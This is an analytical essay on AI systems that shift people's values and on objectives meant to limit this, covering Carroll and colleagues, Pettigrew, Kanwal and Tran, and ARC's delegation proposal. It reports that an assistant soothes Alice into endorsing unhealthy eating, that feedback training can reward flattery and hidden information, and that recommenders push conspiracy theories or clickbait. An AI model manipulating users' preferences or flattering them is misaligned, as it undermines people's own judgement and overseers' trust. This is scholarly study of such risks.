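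Misjudging how much one will change may matter less for a self-veto, because the optimiser supplies the forecast. The harder problem is how much weight people give their present tastes when they know they are choosing for a later self. Quoidbach and colleagues asked some of a group of 170 people what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and the average was $129. They asked the others what they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play within the week, and the average was $80. A present self with a veto could similarly give up a good future to protect a taste that would have faded anyway.

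Quoidbach and colleagues suspect that people resist the idea of changing partly because they think their present values are admirable and their preferences wise. Hawkins similarly says that valuing something partly means believing one is right to value it, so a future without it looks like a mistake. But she adds that it isn't always a mistake to remove something of great value from one's own life. Painting could be as worthwhile as Sharon believes, and she could still be better off without it. However, the same psychology is at work in Bob when he refuses the conspiracy theories, so we can't use it to decide whose refusal to overrule.

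### Approval that the optimiser produced

If present selves judge this badly, designers might let the later self judge instead. Carroll and colleagues call one version of this the final-reward objective:

maximise the expected value of Σ R_θH(step t), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here θH is the person's final cognitive state, and its reward function scores every step, including those that earlier selves lived through. People's judgements usually improve with time and experience, so it is reasonable to think that the best assessment of a stretch of life comes from looking back on it.

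Carroll and colleagues describe the objective as "carte blanche" for influence, because the earlier selves' evaluations do not count at all. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her later satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes them and supports her fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though her initial self would have been horrified.

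Bob's case shows how easily final-reward scoring can justify changing a person. Moment-by-moment scoring makes his conversion worthwhile only from the third step. Final-reward scoring makes it worthwhile at one step, because the converted Bob gives that step +100, while an unconverted Bob would have given inaction +10. Final-reward scoring also applies a person's final preferences to earlier steps, so an optimiser could put someone through nine steps they hated and, at the tenth, change them into someone who approved of all ten.

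Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare responses after reading them, when any effect on their judgement has already happened. Without special precautions, such training can reward chatbots for flattering people or hiding information.

Sharon and Alice would both object beforehand and approve afterwards, so later approval can't show whether a change was growth or tampering. Sharon's approval is more credible because the medication is meant to treat depression, and praise from patients is a by-product. If the manufacturer had adjusted the drug until every patient praised it, Sharon's praise would be no more credible than Alice's.

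A defender of the future-based view can answer that its standard is welfare rather than approval. This answer helps if welfare includes goods that can be checked from outside, such as health or friendship. For example, Alice's eating habits may shorten her life however content she is. The answer helps a hedonist less, because a person whom the optimiser has altered to be happier really is happier.

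### Scoring each moment by the self who lives it

Another way to respect later selves is the moment-by-moment scoring that rewarded Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time-reward objective and prove a theorem about its consequences.

The theorem covers simplified cases with a finite number of states, no chance, and only two possible cognitive states for the person. The person starts in the first cognitive state and can reach the second only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a situation it is able to bring about. They can never go back. The result depends on two long-run averages of score per step. The first is what some course of action could earn after the switch, by the second self's values. The second is the best the AI could earn without ever causing the switch, by the first self's values. If the first average exceeds the second by some positive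 margin, then over a long enough horizon every policy that is best by real-time reward will influence the person.

The reasoning is that moving someone into the second state causes a limited, one-time loss, while the gain recurs at every step they stay there. If the switch loses 1,000 and each later step gains 1, the gains from influence outweigh the loss after about a thousand steps, and a larger loss only delays that point. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's example, since he returns to his original views when the showings stop, but the example follows the same pattern.

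The conditions require only that the second self be easier to satisfy by their own values than the first was by theirs, whether or not the change is good. If medication would make Sharon easier to satisfy in this sense, the objective would reward giving it to her, but it would equally reward changing her so that she needs very little to be delighted. If no easier-to-satisfy self is within reach, the theorem gives no reason to expect influence.

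A shorter horizon prevents influence that takes a long time to carry out or to be rewarded, but Carroll and colleagues show that it leaves other kinds in place. Clickbait gets clicks at once, and users lose trust in the recommendations only later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. A system that looks further ahead may avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

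### Counting only unforced approval

The natural reply is that a later self's approval should count only when nobody engineered it. This would exclude converted Bob's approval but include that of people with locked-in syndrome who come to rate their lives as good, since they adapted to their circumstances without a system adjusting them until they approved.

Carroll and colleagues examine an objective that scores each moment by the values the person would probably have held at that moment if the AI had done nothing. Bob would have kept his original views, so the conspiracy theories score badly and the AI leaves him alone. Unlike a permanent freeze on values, this objective also lets the standard change as people grow older and change their minds for themselves.

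The objective still fails in other cases. Sharon would not develop a taste for the medicated life without the medication, so the medicated life would be judged by her unmedicated values and rejected. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the objective gives up on helping people improve beyond how they would have developed anyway. It also does not prevent all influence. Derek would keep wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the AI would still push him into that life, as it would under the initial-reward objective.

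Another option in the paper is to forbid the AI from altering how the person's values develop at all, and then let each self score its own moment. This removes the AI's influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it permits is inaction. It would also prevent a therapy chatbot from doing most of what it is for.

We can't tell which approval deserves trust by asking whether it was "unforced". Nobody pressed Sharon to take pride in her depression. She developed that pride over years as a way of living with an illness she couldn't escape, and it now keeps her from a better life. A prisoner who slowly stops wanting to go outside has adapted in much the same way. A change made by a drug that acts directly on the brain is about as far from unforced adaptation as possible, yet Sharon's later approval of it seems credible.

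An optimiser could also satisfy the rule without changing anyone's values directly. It could arrange for a man to lose contact with his friends and then leave him to get used to being alone. He would adapt as spontaneously as anyone else, but to circumstances the optimiser had chosen.

Excluding such cases requires asking who chose the circumstances, what they were trying to achieve, and whether the person could have understood and resisted the change. The later self's approval can't answer these questions about legitimate value change, because the same process produced that approval. Someone has to decide which influences were acceptable, and the original Bob and the conspiracy theorist would probably disagree about that too.

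## Giving every self a say

A designer might try consulting both original Bob and the conspiracy theorist instead of choosing between them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes averaging the values of a person's past, present and future selves, so that each has some influence on the decision. Carroll and colleagues instead propose letting every self the person could become block any policy it rates below inaction.

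### A decision made on behalf of a group

When Pettigrew was considering adopting a child, he had to work out which values to decide by, since parenthood might change his own. He explains his answer in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post about the book. He thinks of a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self makes the group's decisions for now, and will later hand that power to its successor. (Whether these selves are really different people is a separate question.)

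The present self makes decisions that affect future selves, so it must give some weight to their values, though it may give a bit more to its own. It may also have to give some weight to the values of past selves, even though they will never experience the outcome. Pettigrew's reason is that the present self may owe a debt of gratitude to an earlier self whose sacrifices put it where it is.

The value of an outcome is then

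w₁ × (past self's rating) + w₂ × (present self's rating) + w₃ × (future self's rating)

where the three weights add up to 1. Only the values come from the whole group. The present self alone supplies the probabilities of the various outcomes.

Suppose a woman called Nina is deciding whether to have a child. She doesn't much want one now, but she wanted one badly ten years ago, and she expects she would love being a parent.

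| | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
| Past Nina | 9 | 3 |
| Present Nina | 3 | 7 |
| Future Nina | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row combines ratings from two people Nina might become. The 9 is how she would rate motherhood as a mother, and the 7 is how she would rate her life if she were childless.

| Weights (past, present, future) | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
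| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

If her past self has no weight, Nina should have a child only if her future self gets more than two thirds of the total. In the third row, present and future Nina are weighted equally, and giving past Nina a weight of 0.2 is enough to change the answer. Perhaps past Nina turned down a job abroad to stay near relatives who could help with a baby, and present Nina feels indebted to her.

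Nina's beliefs can also change the result. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that she would rate motherhood at 9 and a 20% chance that she would rate it at 4. Her future self's expected rating then falls to 8, which lowers the second row's score for having a child to 6.5, below the score for not having one.

Pettigrew accepts that his constraints allow a wide range of weights. Giving future Nina no weight would be wrong, but weights of 0.5 and 0.7 both seem defensible, and they lead to opposite decisions. This may be acceptable for a woman making up her own mind, but it's less helpful for someone programming an optimiser, who has to enter a specific weight.

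Carroll and colleagues think the approach makes significant progress but raise two difficulties. A person who reconsiders the weights at each decision may make inconsistent plans. Nina might start trying to adopt while giving her future self a weight of 0.7, then withdraw a year later because she has decided that 0.5 is fairer. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate a person's values from the weight they give to other selves. If present Nina's rating of 3 already takes into account how happy she would be as a mother, adding future Nina's 9 counts that happiness twice.

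Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities, which express what a person values at one time, from global utilities, which combine the local utilities of different times and should guide decisions. This distinction would in principle let Nina avoid double counting by averaging only local utilities. But she would have to say how much she wants a child while ignoring how she expects to feel about one later, which many people might find hard to do.

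### When the optimiser decides which selves exist

Nina's calculation counts only the future self that each option would produce. This can go badly wrong if an optimiser chooses the option, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. A person's first self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that influence would produce rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points.

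The paper uses these figures against moment-by-moment scoring, which favours influence here over all but the shortest horizons. Averaging the selves' ratings can also wrongly favour influence. If the optimiser influences the person, both selves exist, and with equal weights their ratings of influence average 10. If it does nothing, only the first self exists, and the rating is 5. The optimiser would therefore influence the person even though neither self wants it to, because influence creates a self who gives everything high ratings.

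One remedy is to count both selves whichever option the optimiser takes. Inaction then averages 15 and influence 10, so inaction wins. But this gives weight to selves who will never exist. If Nina stayed childless, she would have to consider how the mother she never became would have rated her life.

If Bob's two selves count equally, each showing of the conspiracy theories gets an average rating of 0 and each step of inaction gets −45, so the optimiser would convert him. Original Bob would need about 65% of the weight to prevent this. Diana's ratings of exercise have the same structure, so giving her tired self that much weight would stop the AI trainer from nudging her off the couch. Designers could use different weights for Bob and Diana, but they would first have to decide which change was good.

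Averaging also requires ratings on a common scale. If the conspiracy theorist uses bigger numbers than original Bob, he gains influence even if he cares no more about the result, and it isn't clear how anyone could check whether he does.

### A veto for every self

Requiring all the selves to agree avoids these comparisons. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* considers a related problem about nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. A common test of whether a nudge is legitimate relies on the person's own judgement afterwards, when the nudge may have changed their values. Pettigrew looks for an alternative. According to Carroll and colleagues, his test requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

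Carroll and colleagues' condition of unambiguous desirability extends this idea to long sequences of actions. With V(π, θ) again standing for the total reward that policy π would earn by the values of self θ, a policy is unambiguously desirable if

V(π, θ) ≥ V(inaction, θ) for every self θ that the person could become.

The self-veto is the special case in which only the starting self θ₀ has to approve the policy. Any policy that every self approves therefore passes the self-veto, but a later self may reject a policy that θ₀ approves.

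Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if none of the parties would do better by walking away. Their condition is slightly stricter than Pettigrew's test, which uses each self's global judgement. Under Pettigrew's test, tired Diana could approve a nudge that scores −100 by her present values, because she cares about how she will feel later.

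Inaction always satisfies the condition, so the condition alone would let a system do nothing even when it could help. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second requirement and call the combined rule ParetoUD. Among the unambiguously desirable policies, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another.

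Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or leave Taylor stuck. The self who takes up either career would prefer it to the other, but all of Taylor's selves consider being stuck the worst outcome. Both careers are therefore unambiguously desirable, and ParetoUD requires the system to encourage one of them. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but this is true only of its first requirement. Inaction fails the second in Taylor's case, because every self prefers either career to being stuck.

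ParetoUD does not settle which career Taylor should have. Carroll and colleagues break the tie arbitrarily and suggest that later work could look for a way to share the gains fairly among the selves. Pettigrew's average could be that method. It would be less dangerous there than on its own, because the vetoes would already have removed every policy that any self rates below inaction. But it would again require putting the selves' ratings on a common scale.

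### What happens to Bob and Derek

Original Bob blocks every showing of the conspiracy theories, as he would under a self-veto, and the conspiracy theorist, who rates inaction lowest, blocks nothing. That leaves only inaction, so original Bob gets what he wants and the conspiracy theorist gets what he likes least, even though each self has the same power to refuse.

Consulting every self can also protect Bob's original views after he has converted, when a self-veto no longer would. Under unambiguous desirability, original Bob still has a veto because Bob can return to his old views if the system stops. The result therefore doesn't depend on when someone asks him. However, Carroll and colleagues count only selves that the person can still reach. If the conversion were permanent, original Bob would no longer count, and only the conspiracy theorist would have a say.

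Derek also gains protection that a self-veto would not give him. His present self would accept the poet's life, but the unhappy poet he would become would block it, so ParetoUD rules it out. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a person's ambitions should count against their later happiness. Sharon, the depressed painter who rejects a treatment she would later welcome, gains nothing, because her later self's approval can't override her present self's veto.

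Unanimous approval can also lead to odd results. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Original Charlie scores drinking two units at 0, but anxious Charlie scores it at −5. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless list making him anxious as the ParetoUD policy, though they mark its desirability as hard to assess.

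It passes because, under the rule, each self compares two amounts of water but does not judge whether it is better to be calm or anxious. Anxious Charlie prefers two units to one, and his anxiety counts equally against both. No self is worse off by its own values, but Charlie goes from −1 to −5 by the values he holds at each time. This would look like a clear loss if we could compare his selves on a common scale, but part of the rule's appeal was that it avoids such comparisons.

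### Too many judges

Bob has only two selves in the example. A real person could become a great many, and each one is another test that a policy must pass. Adding a self can therefore never make more policies unambiguously desirable, and it may remove some. If each self had a 95% chance of accepting a helpful policy, independently of the others, the policy would satisfy all of 20 selves about 36% of the time and all of 100 selves less than 1% of the time. (A person's possible selves would share many values, so the real decline would probably be slower.)

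Carroll and colleagues count a self as reachable if at least one policy gives it any chance of occurring. The list therefore includes selves that nobody intends to create, and it grows with the system's power to change people. A simple recommender might be able to make Bob somewhat more or less interested in politics, but a very powerful optimiser might be able to turn him into someone who rates every kind of help below being left alone. That possible Bob would block all help for the actual Bob. The rule would therefore be most likely to stop the optimisers that people have most reason to restrain from acting.

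Adding wiser selves does not solve the problem. The selves that people aspire to be may be unreachable, and Carroll and colleagues mostly leave such selves out. If designers added an ideal Diana who always knew when exercise was worth it, she would only have the same veto as every other self, so she could refuse something the others had accepted but couldn't overrule tired Diana's veto.

The obvious way to make the rule less restrictive is to exclude some selves from the vote. If designers excluded tired Diana on the grounds that tiredness distorts her judgement, the rule would allow the nudge. But excluding original Bob would also allow the conspiracy theories, so the designers would need a reason other than the numbers to exclude Diana's tired self but not Bob's original one. Carroll and colleagues proposed unanimity partly to avoid specifying which influences are legitimate, and choosing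 which selves may vote raises the same question.

Some choices of this kind are easier to defend than others. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit called epistemic integrity, which a system violates if it is expected to increase a person's factual errors on matters that shape their preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this would count against converting Bob but not against Diana's workout. The limit relies on evidence about the world instead of a ranking of selves. But they apply it only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements, and it offers little help with Derek, who may be well informed about the poet's life.

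Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role rather than preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. Such standards might let a personal trainer pester Diana, because that is part of a trainer's job, but forbid a news feed from converting Bob. This seems closer to how people judge human helpers. However, the people who negotiate the standards would then decide which changes are acceptable, perhaps without involving Bob or Diana.

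### What counts as doing nothing

As with the self-veto, the result depends heavily on how designers define inaction. Suppose a company is replacing an old recommender that shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step. If "doing nothing" means showing him nothing, original Bob's veto keeps the theories away. If it means leaving the old recommendations in place, the result reverses, even though Bob's values are the same. Original Bob would welcome seeing fewer conspiracy theories, but his conspiracy-theorist self would block any reduction, so the only policy left would be to keep showing them.

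Carroll and colleagues compare using the system with the system not existing. This comparison is reasonably clear before anyone has used the system, but less so for someone who has relied on a therapy chatbot for three years, because withdrawing the chatbot now is quite different from never having offered it. Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

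Even a clearly defined baseline can set the wrong standard. Suppose a man with a gambling addiction will lose his house if nobody intervenes. If the self who wants to gamble prefers being left alone to any interference, unanimity rules out help, and the man's recovered self can't reverse that decision. A harmful baseline can also make the rule too permissive. If all his selves dread losing the house, they might all accept a policy that saves it but leaves him lonely and in debt, because each would be comparing it with losing the house. Pareto efficiency would exclude that policy only if another one were at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

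Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. Their limit called bounded influence measures how far a system moves a person's preferences from where they would have been under a reference policy:

gap at time t = distance between the expected preferences under the system and under the reference policy

The gap must stay below a cap at all times, and its total over the whole period must stay within a budget. The reference policy may be minimal intervention, but one suggestion for education is a human tutor.

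The choice of comparison can change the result, as an invented example shows. A pupil's interest in mathematics would stay at 3 out of 10 without help, rise from 3 to 5 to 7 with a human tutor, and rise from 3 to 6 to 8 with an AI tutor. Compared with no help, the AI tutor's gaps are 0, 3 and 5, a total of 8. Compared with the human tutor, they are 0, 1 and 1, a total of 2. With a budget of 4, the AI tutor fails the first comparison and passes the second.

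The measure can also miss large changes because it compares averages. Suppose an AI had an even chance of moving someone's preference to 0 or to 10 on some scale, and the baseline would have left it at 5. The expected preference would be 5 in both cases, so the gap would be zero, even though the AI was certain to change the person drastically.

Bounded influence does not depend on whether any self approves of the change. A large improvement uses up as much of the budget as an equally large deterioration, so with minimal intervention as the baseline, helping the gambler to lose all interest in betting might exceed the budget. Kanwal and Tran concede something close to this when they say that their "agency constraint" relies on a no-intervention baseline, which suits the prevention of manipulation but is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm. (None of their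 formal limits has that name, but bounded influence is the one that uses such a baseline.) They mention discrimination, addiction and violence, and argue that preserving a person's agency may then require intervention.

The concession about discrimination is harder to limit to special cases than the one about addiction. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in work, care and obedience. A woman who has learned to expect little from her career may want little from it. An AI that leaves her preferences alone preserves the effects of those influences, and almost everyone's preferences may show such effects to some degree. Kanwal and Tran accept that designers must therefore commit to a view about which changes count as improvements.

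When it is unclear what someone wants, or when their preferences conflict, Kanwal and Tran would have the system protect the person's ability to shape their own future instead of committing to one objective. For the gambler, this could mean protecting his savings, so that he has more options later whichever self he becomes, without trying to change how he feels about gambling. But if he wanted to bet the savings tonight, he would still see the system as interfering.

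## Approving change one step at a time

The rules so far compare how a person's selves rate the options. Another approach is to ignore these ratings and examine how the person got from one set of values to the other.

Two hypothetical people, Daniel and Elsa, both come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert, but he suspects that jazz has some value he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but eventually loves the music as much as the friend who took him. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both could be glad of their new taste, but most people would see a great deal wrong with how Elsa acquired hers and nothing wrong with how Daniel acquired his.

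### What makes a change legitimate

On one account, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way. Daniel could have given up in any week. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason to start, one based on a partial grasp of something good that he couldn't yet fully appreciate. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to steer the change.

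The account leaves open whether loving jazz is good. This is its main attraction for anyone designing a veto, because it seems to let them settle Bob's case by asking only whether he was steering, without ranking original Bob against the conspiracy theorist.

Bob's case is one of the unclear ones. It seems most like Finley's. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system started showing videos about it, and was obsessed a few weeks later. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app at any time. But Finley had no earlier interest in jazz to pursue, the company's revenue influenced what the system recommended, and such feeds can become compulsive. Finley's change seems partly legitimate and partly not, but a veto can only block or allow the whole change.

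Being free to stop may also not be enough. Suppose an altruist learns that a novel turns most of its readers into egoists. The novel contains no false claims or bad logic, and she can put it down at any page. Reading it would pass the test of self-direction, yet she could reasonably refuse to open it. If she read it, she would probably think afterwards that her hesitation was silly.

A further test might treat persuasion as suspect if it would have worked with any message. A hypnotist who could convince Bob of anything would fail this test. The novel would pass, since its effect depends on what it says. But the test may be too strict, because people also grow attached to whichever town and family they are born into, and few people would call that brainwashing.

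Another objection is that the account forbids changes that everyone involved would welcome. Some changes in values could be like crossing a hanging bridge, where a person may have to commit to the whole crossing because stopping halfway is dangerous. If both the present self and a wiser, better-informed later self would endorse such a change, it is hard to see why the lack of a safe stopping point should matter.

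A defender of step-by-step approval can admit that an irreversible change might be good and still refuse it. Pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful would fail the test, because nobody could back out. Ruling out such a change is a serious drawback. The argument for accepting it is that nobody can consult the wiser later self, and there may be several possible later selves who disagree. If designers allowed irreversible changes on the supposed authority of such a self, almost any change could qualify.

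A harder problem is that a person may still be able to turn back but no longer want to. Sharon, the depressed painter, could stop taking her medication on any day, but once it had changed her personality she would not want to. Elsa's cult might leave its doors unlocked because its members would not want to leave. Whether someone turns back depends on the values they hold at the time, and those values are what is changing.

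### Choosing whom to trust next

One proposal that builds on this dependence is in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report is mainly about how to make an AI say truthfully what it knows when camera footage would mislead people. The appendix discusses how the AI should choose its actions if that problem were solved. People could ask it plain questions about a predicted future, such as whether they will have eaten. They could not usefully ask whether a distant future is good, because the answer might require concepts that nobody has yet. One example in the report is whether an alien form of life matters morally.

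Their suggestion is to let people hand over judgement in short steps:

1. The AI considers many possible worlds, for instance one for each action it could take. Most of them contain people who could judge on behalf of today's person, H₀. Usually these are versions of H₀ from the near future.
2. H₀ looks at what would happen to each candidate over the next day or so and picks a favourite, H₁. If tomorrow's H₀ gets fed when the AI locks the door and misses a meal when it doesn't, H₀ will probably pick the one who got fed.
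3. H₁ picks H₂ in the same way, H₂ picks H₃, and so on. These people don't exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom they would pick.
4. After a great many rounds, the AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate, H_limit, would like best.

A person can choose someone else as their delegate, or even a machine, for example because they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely. If the world involves chance, each person picks a probability distribution over delegates instead of a single delegate, and Christiano and colleagues leave open how to combine those delegates' verdicts.

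For example, someone in 2028 may have no idea whether a life in 2030 is going well. But they can probably tell whether 2029 looks all right, and if it does, they can leave the judgment about 2030 to the person in 2029, who will know more.

Approving change one step at a time is a good answer to L. A. Paul's worry that people can't judge a life before they have lived it, because nobody in the chain has to judge a life very different from their own. It also allows far more growth than a self-veto does, because the present self, H₀, has a say only over the next self, H₁, and after that has to trust H₁'s choice.

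Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong. They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. People hope to reach good conclusions eventually by passing their judgement along in what the appendix calls a "bucket brigade", and they could be just as cautious with the AI as they are now. Christiano and colleagues argue that whether the chain leads somewhere good is much the same question with AI as without it, and they do not claim that it does.

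The comparison depends on some generous assumptions, which the appendix lists. The AI must be able to keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources and keeps options open, and people must be content for it to do little more than the basics while they work out what they want. Everyone in the chain must also be basically reasonable. If all this holds, nobody hurries the people in the chain or pushes them in a particular direction.

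Without those assumptions, the comparison with ordinary life is much weaker, because errors that are all pushed in one direction do not cancel out. Suppose a person's values move by 0.1 points a day on some scale. If the direction is random each day, they will typically end up about 6 points from where they started after ten years, since most of the movements offset each other. If something pushes every movement the same way, they will end up 365 points away, even though no single day's change would look different from one in the random case.

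### Gandhi and the one per cent pill

Even without errors, the chain can end somewhere that the first person would hate. The Gandhi of our earlier example refused a pill that would make him want to kill people. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander offers him $1 million to take a weaker pill, which reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. This looks like a good deal, because a Gandhi with 99% of his original reluctance is still a pacifist and could save lives by giving the money to charity. After he takes the pill, he gets the same offer again.

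Suppose original Gandhi would go as far as five pills, because he is sure that he would still pursue his pacifist ideals at 95% and is not sure below that. By the time somebody offers him the sixth pill, however, the man deciding is 95%-Gandhi, who cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't see 90% as a disaster. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five points more murderous than himself, the steps go like this:

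| Who decides | Lowest level he accepts | Total paid when he gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gandhi (100%) | 95% | $5 million |
| 95%-Gandhi | 90% | $10 million |
| 90%-Gandhi | 85% | $15 million |
| … | … | … |
| 5%-Gandhi | 0% | $100 million |

None of the twenty Gandhis makes a mistake by his own standards, yet the last becomes a man with no reluctance to murder. Each Gandhi measures the five-point drop from his own level of reluctance, so approval of each step doesn't imply approval of several steps together. Original Gandhi accepts becoming 95%-Gandhi, and 95%-Gandhi accepts becoming 90%-Gandhi, but original Gandhi would not accept becoming 90%-Gandhi.

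Original Gandhi could avoid this by looking further ahead. If he foresees that 95%-Gandhi will keep taking pills, he can treat the first pill as a decision to take all hundred, and refuse it. But then he gives up a million dollars to avoid a pill that would barely have changed him. In the chain of delegates, nobody can look ahead in this way, since each person judges only the next day or so. That restriction makes sense when the distant future is too strange to judge, but it makes much less sense here, because original Gandhi understands what a murderer is.

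The passage of time alone can have the same effect as Gandhi's pills. Alexander describes playing a computer game one evening and meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem very attractive and ten minutes less sleep seems trivial, so he decides to stop at 12:10. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. This somewhat weakens the reassurance that the chain is no worse than ordinary life, because people in ordinary life often end up doing what they had resolved not to do.

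### Becoming more altruistic

Gandhi takes the pills for money, but a chain of changes may be unsafe even when nobody is paying. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a chain in which every self changes only because he wants to be a better person. Armstrong uses it to criticise coherent extrapolated volition, the idea of deferring to an idealised self.

The first self wants to value other people more. The second becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. The third can't see why humans should count for more than other sentient creatures, so he values them all equally. The fourth values all living things, because sentience has no clear boundary. Life has no clear boundary either (viruses are hard to classify), so the fifth values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth thinks that anything can be beautiful to the right observer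 and values everything. The seventh is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world without change.

Armstrong claims only that such a drift is possible. He gives the seventh self no credit for having developed from the first, because he thinks torture could also make him accept any values, and he would not defer to those.

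One commenter objected that "valuing all worthwhile things" is circular, and that the fifth self should have noticed this because each self is supposed to be more intelligent than the last. That seems right about the fifth step, but greater intelligence would expose only errors of reasoning, and not every drift depends on such an error. 95%-Gandhi, for example, reasons correctly from values that have changed slightly. When another reader objected to the logic of the last step, Armstrong replied that anyone unconvinced by his example should substitute a drift of their own.

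It is hard to say where the chain should have stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, imagines in a comment showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI accepts the example and asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Readers disagreed. One thought the first step was already wrong, because "more altruism" is too vague a goal to preserve anyone's values. Another thought only the last step was clearly wrong, because the others had reasons behind them. A third imagines asking the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and the AI asks for his rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

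### When the first self is wrong

The first self's horror is convincing proof that the chain went wrong in Gandhi's case, but the same mechanism can also improve people. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares his reaction to that of an 18th-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. Such a man might accept each argument when he came to it and still be appalled by a summary of where they led. The commenter concludes that the first self should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the steps.

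The problem is that going through the steps is what changes the 18th-century man. Another commenter suggests a simulated argument between his first self and his seventh. If the seventh can persuade the first, the change stands. If he can persuade the first only as far as the fourth self's values, the chain stops there. The man could then hear the case for equality without having lived through the intermediate stages.

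But a commenter asked whether hypnosis and clever manipulation would count as persuasion, since the seventh self might sincerely regard hypnosis as the most considerate way to communicate with a less intelligent person. The commenter amended the rule to forbid any method that the other party would regard as brainwashing or unfair manipulation if he knew all the facts. A further reply was that giving the first self all the morally relevant facts requires knowing which facts are morally relevant, and that is a large part of what the process was supposed to find out.

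The debate is still more informative than either self's opinion alone. If the seventh self can't persuade the first even slightly that all life should be destroyed, something has probably gone wrong. Success would be harder to interpret, because the seventh self is much more intelligent than the first.

### An influence that no link can see

In the examples of Gandhi and Armstrong's altruist, the first self would recognise the result as bad. Christiano and colleagues also consider changes that nobody in the chain would notice. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible in the world picks a ten-second advertisement for somebody to watch. Five years later, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes themselves to making them. No day looks worse than the day before, so each delegate approves the next, and H_limit favours paperclips.

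The remedy relies on the fact that this kind of manipulation is rare unless someone is aiming for it. Before seeing the advertisement, the person has no strong preference among the many advertisements they might watch, and would be equally willing to trust the future self that any of them would produce. Almost all of those selves would consider a life of making paperclips pretty bad, and only the one who saw the marketer's choice would favour it.

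Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 possible advertisements. The self who saw the marketer's choice rates the paperclip life at +100, and each of the other 999 selves rates it at −50. The outcome is excellent by the values of the self who lives it, but its average rating across all 1,000 selves is about −50, so the AI should prevent it. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked, or even know that it was manipulative.

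If the influence is widespread, however, averaging can still lead to its approval. If the same marketer supplied most of the advertisements and 900 of the 1,000 selves ended up loving paperclips, the average would be +85. Someone whose likely futures all include the same recommender system may be in roughly this position. Christiano and colleagues would extend the comparison to what adversaries might have done differently, but they are unsure whether an AI could answer questions about that.

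Averaging also discounts good influences that are rare. If one conversation in a thousand would have convinced the 18th-century man that he was wrong about other people's rights, the 999 selves who never had it would outvote the one who did. Christiano and colleagues describe the idea as their best current guess and expect many complications in making it precise.

A simpler protection is to choose in advance what to be influenced by. Someone could decide to let their views change through conversations with friends and books they picked themselves, and have the AI shield them from everything else. This avoids having to recognise manipulation, but friends may have their own ambitions and AI advisers. People also form many of their views by arguing with others who are trying to win, and it may be hard to keep what is useful in those arguments while screening out the rest.

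### Slowing the drift without stopping growth

Alexander's remedy is for original Gandhi to set a fixed limit before he starts. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary place that people treat as special because they need a line somewhere. Midnight is a better time to stop playing a game than 12:10 because it is a round number. Once the player has committed to midnight, he can see his choice then as either stopping or probably playing all night.

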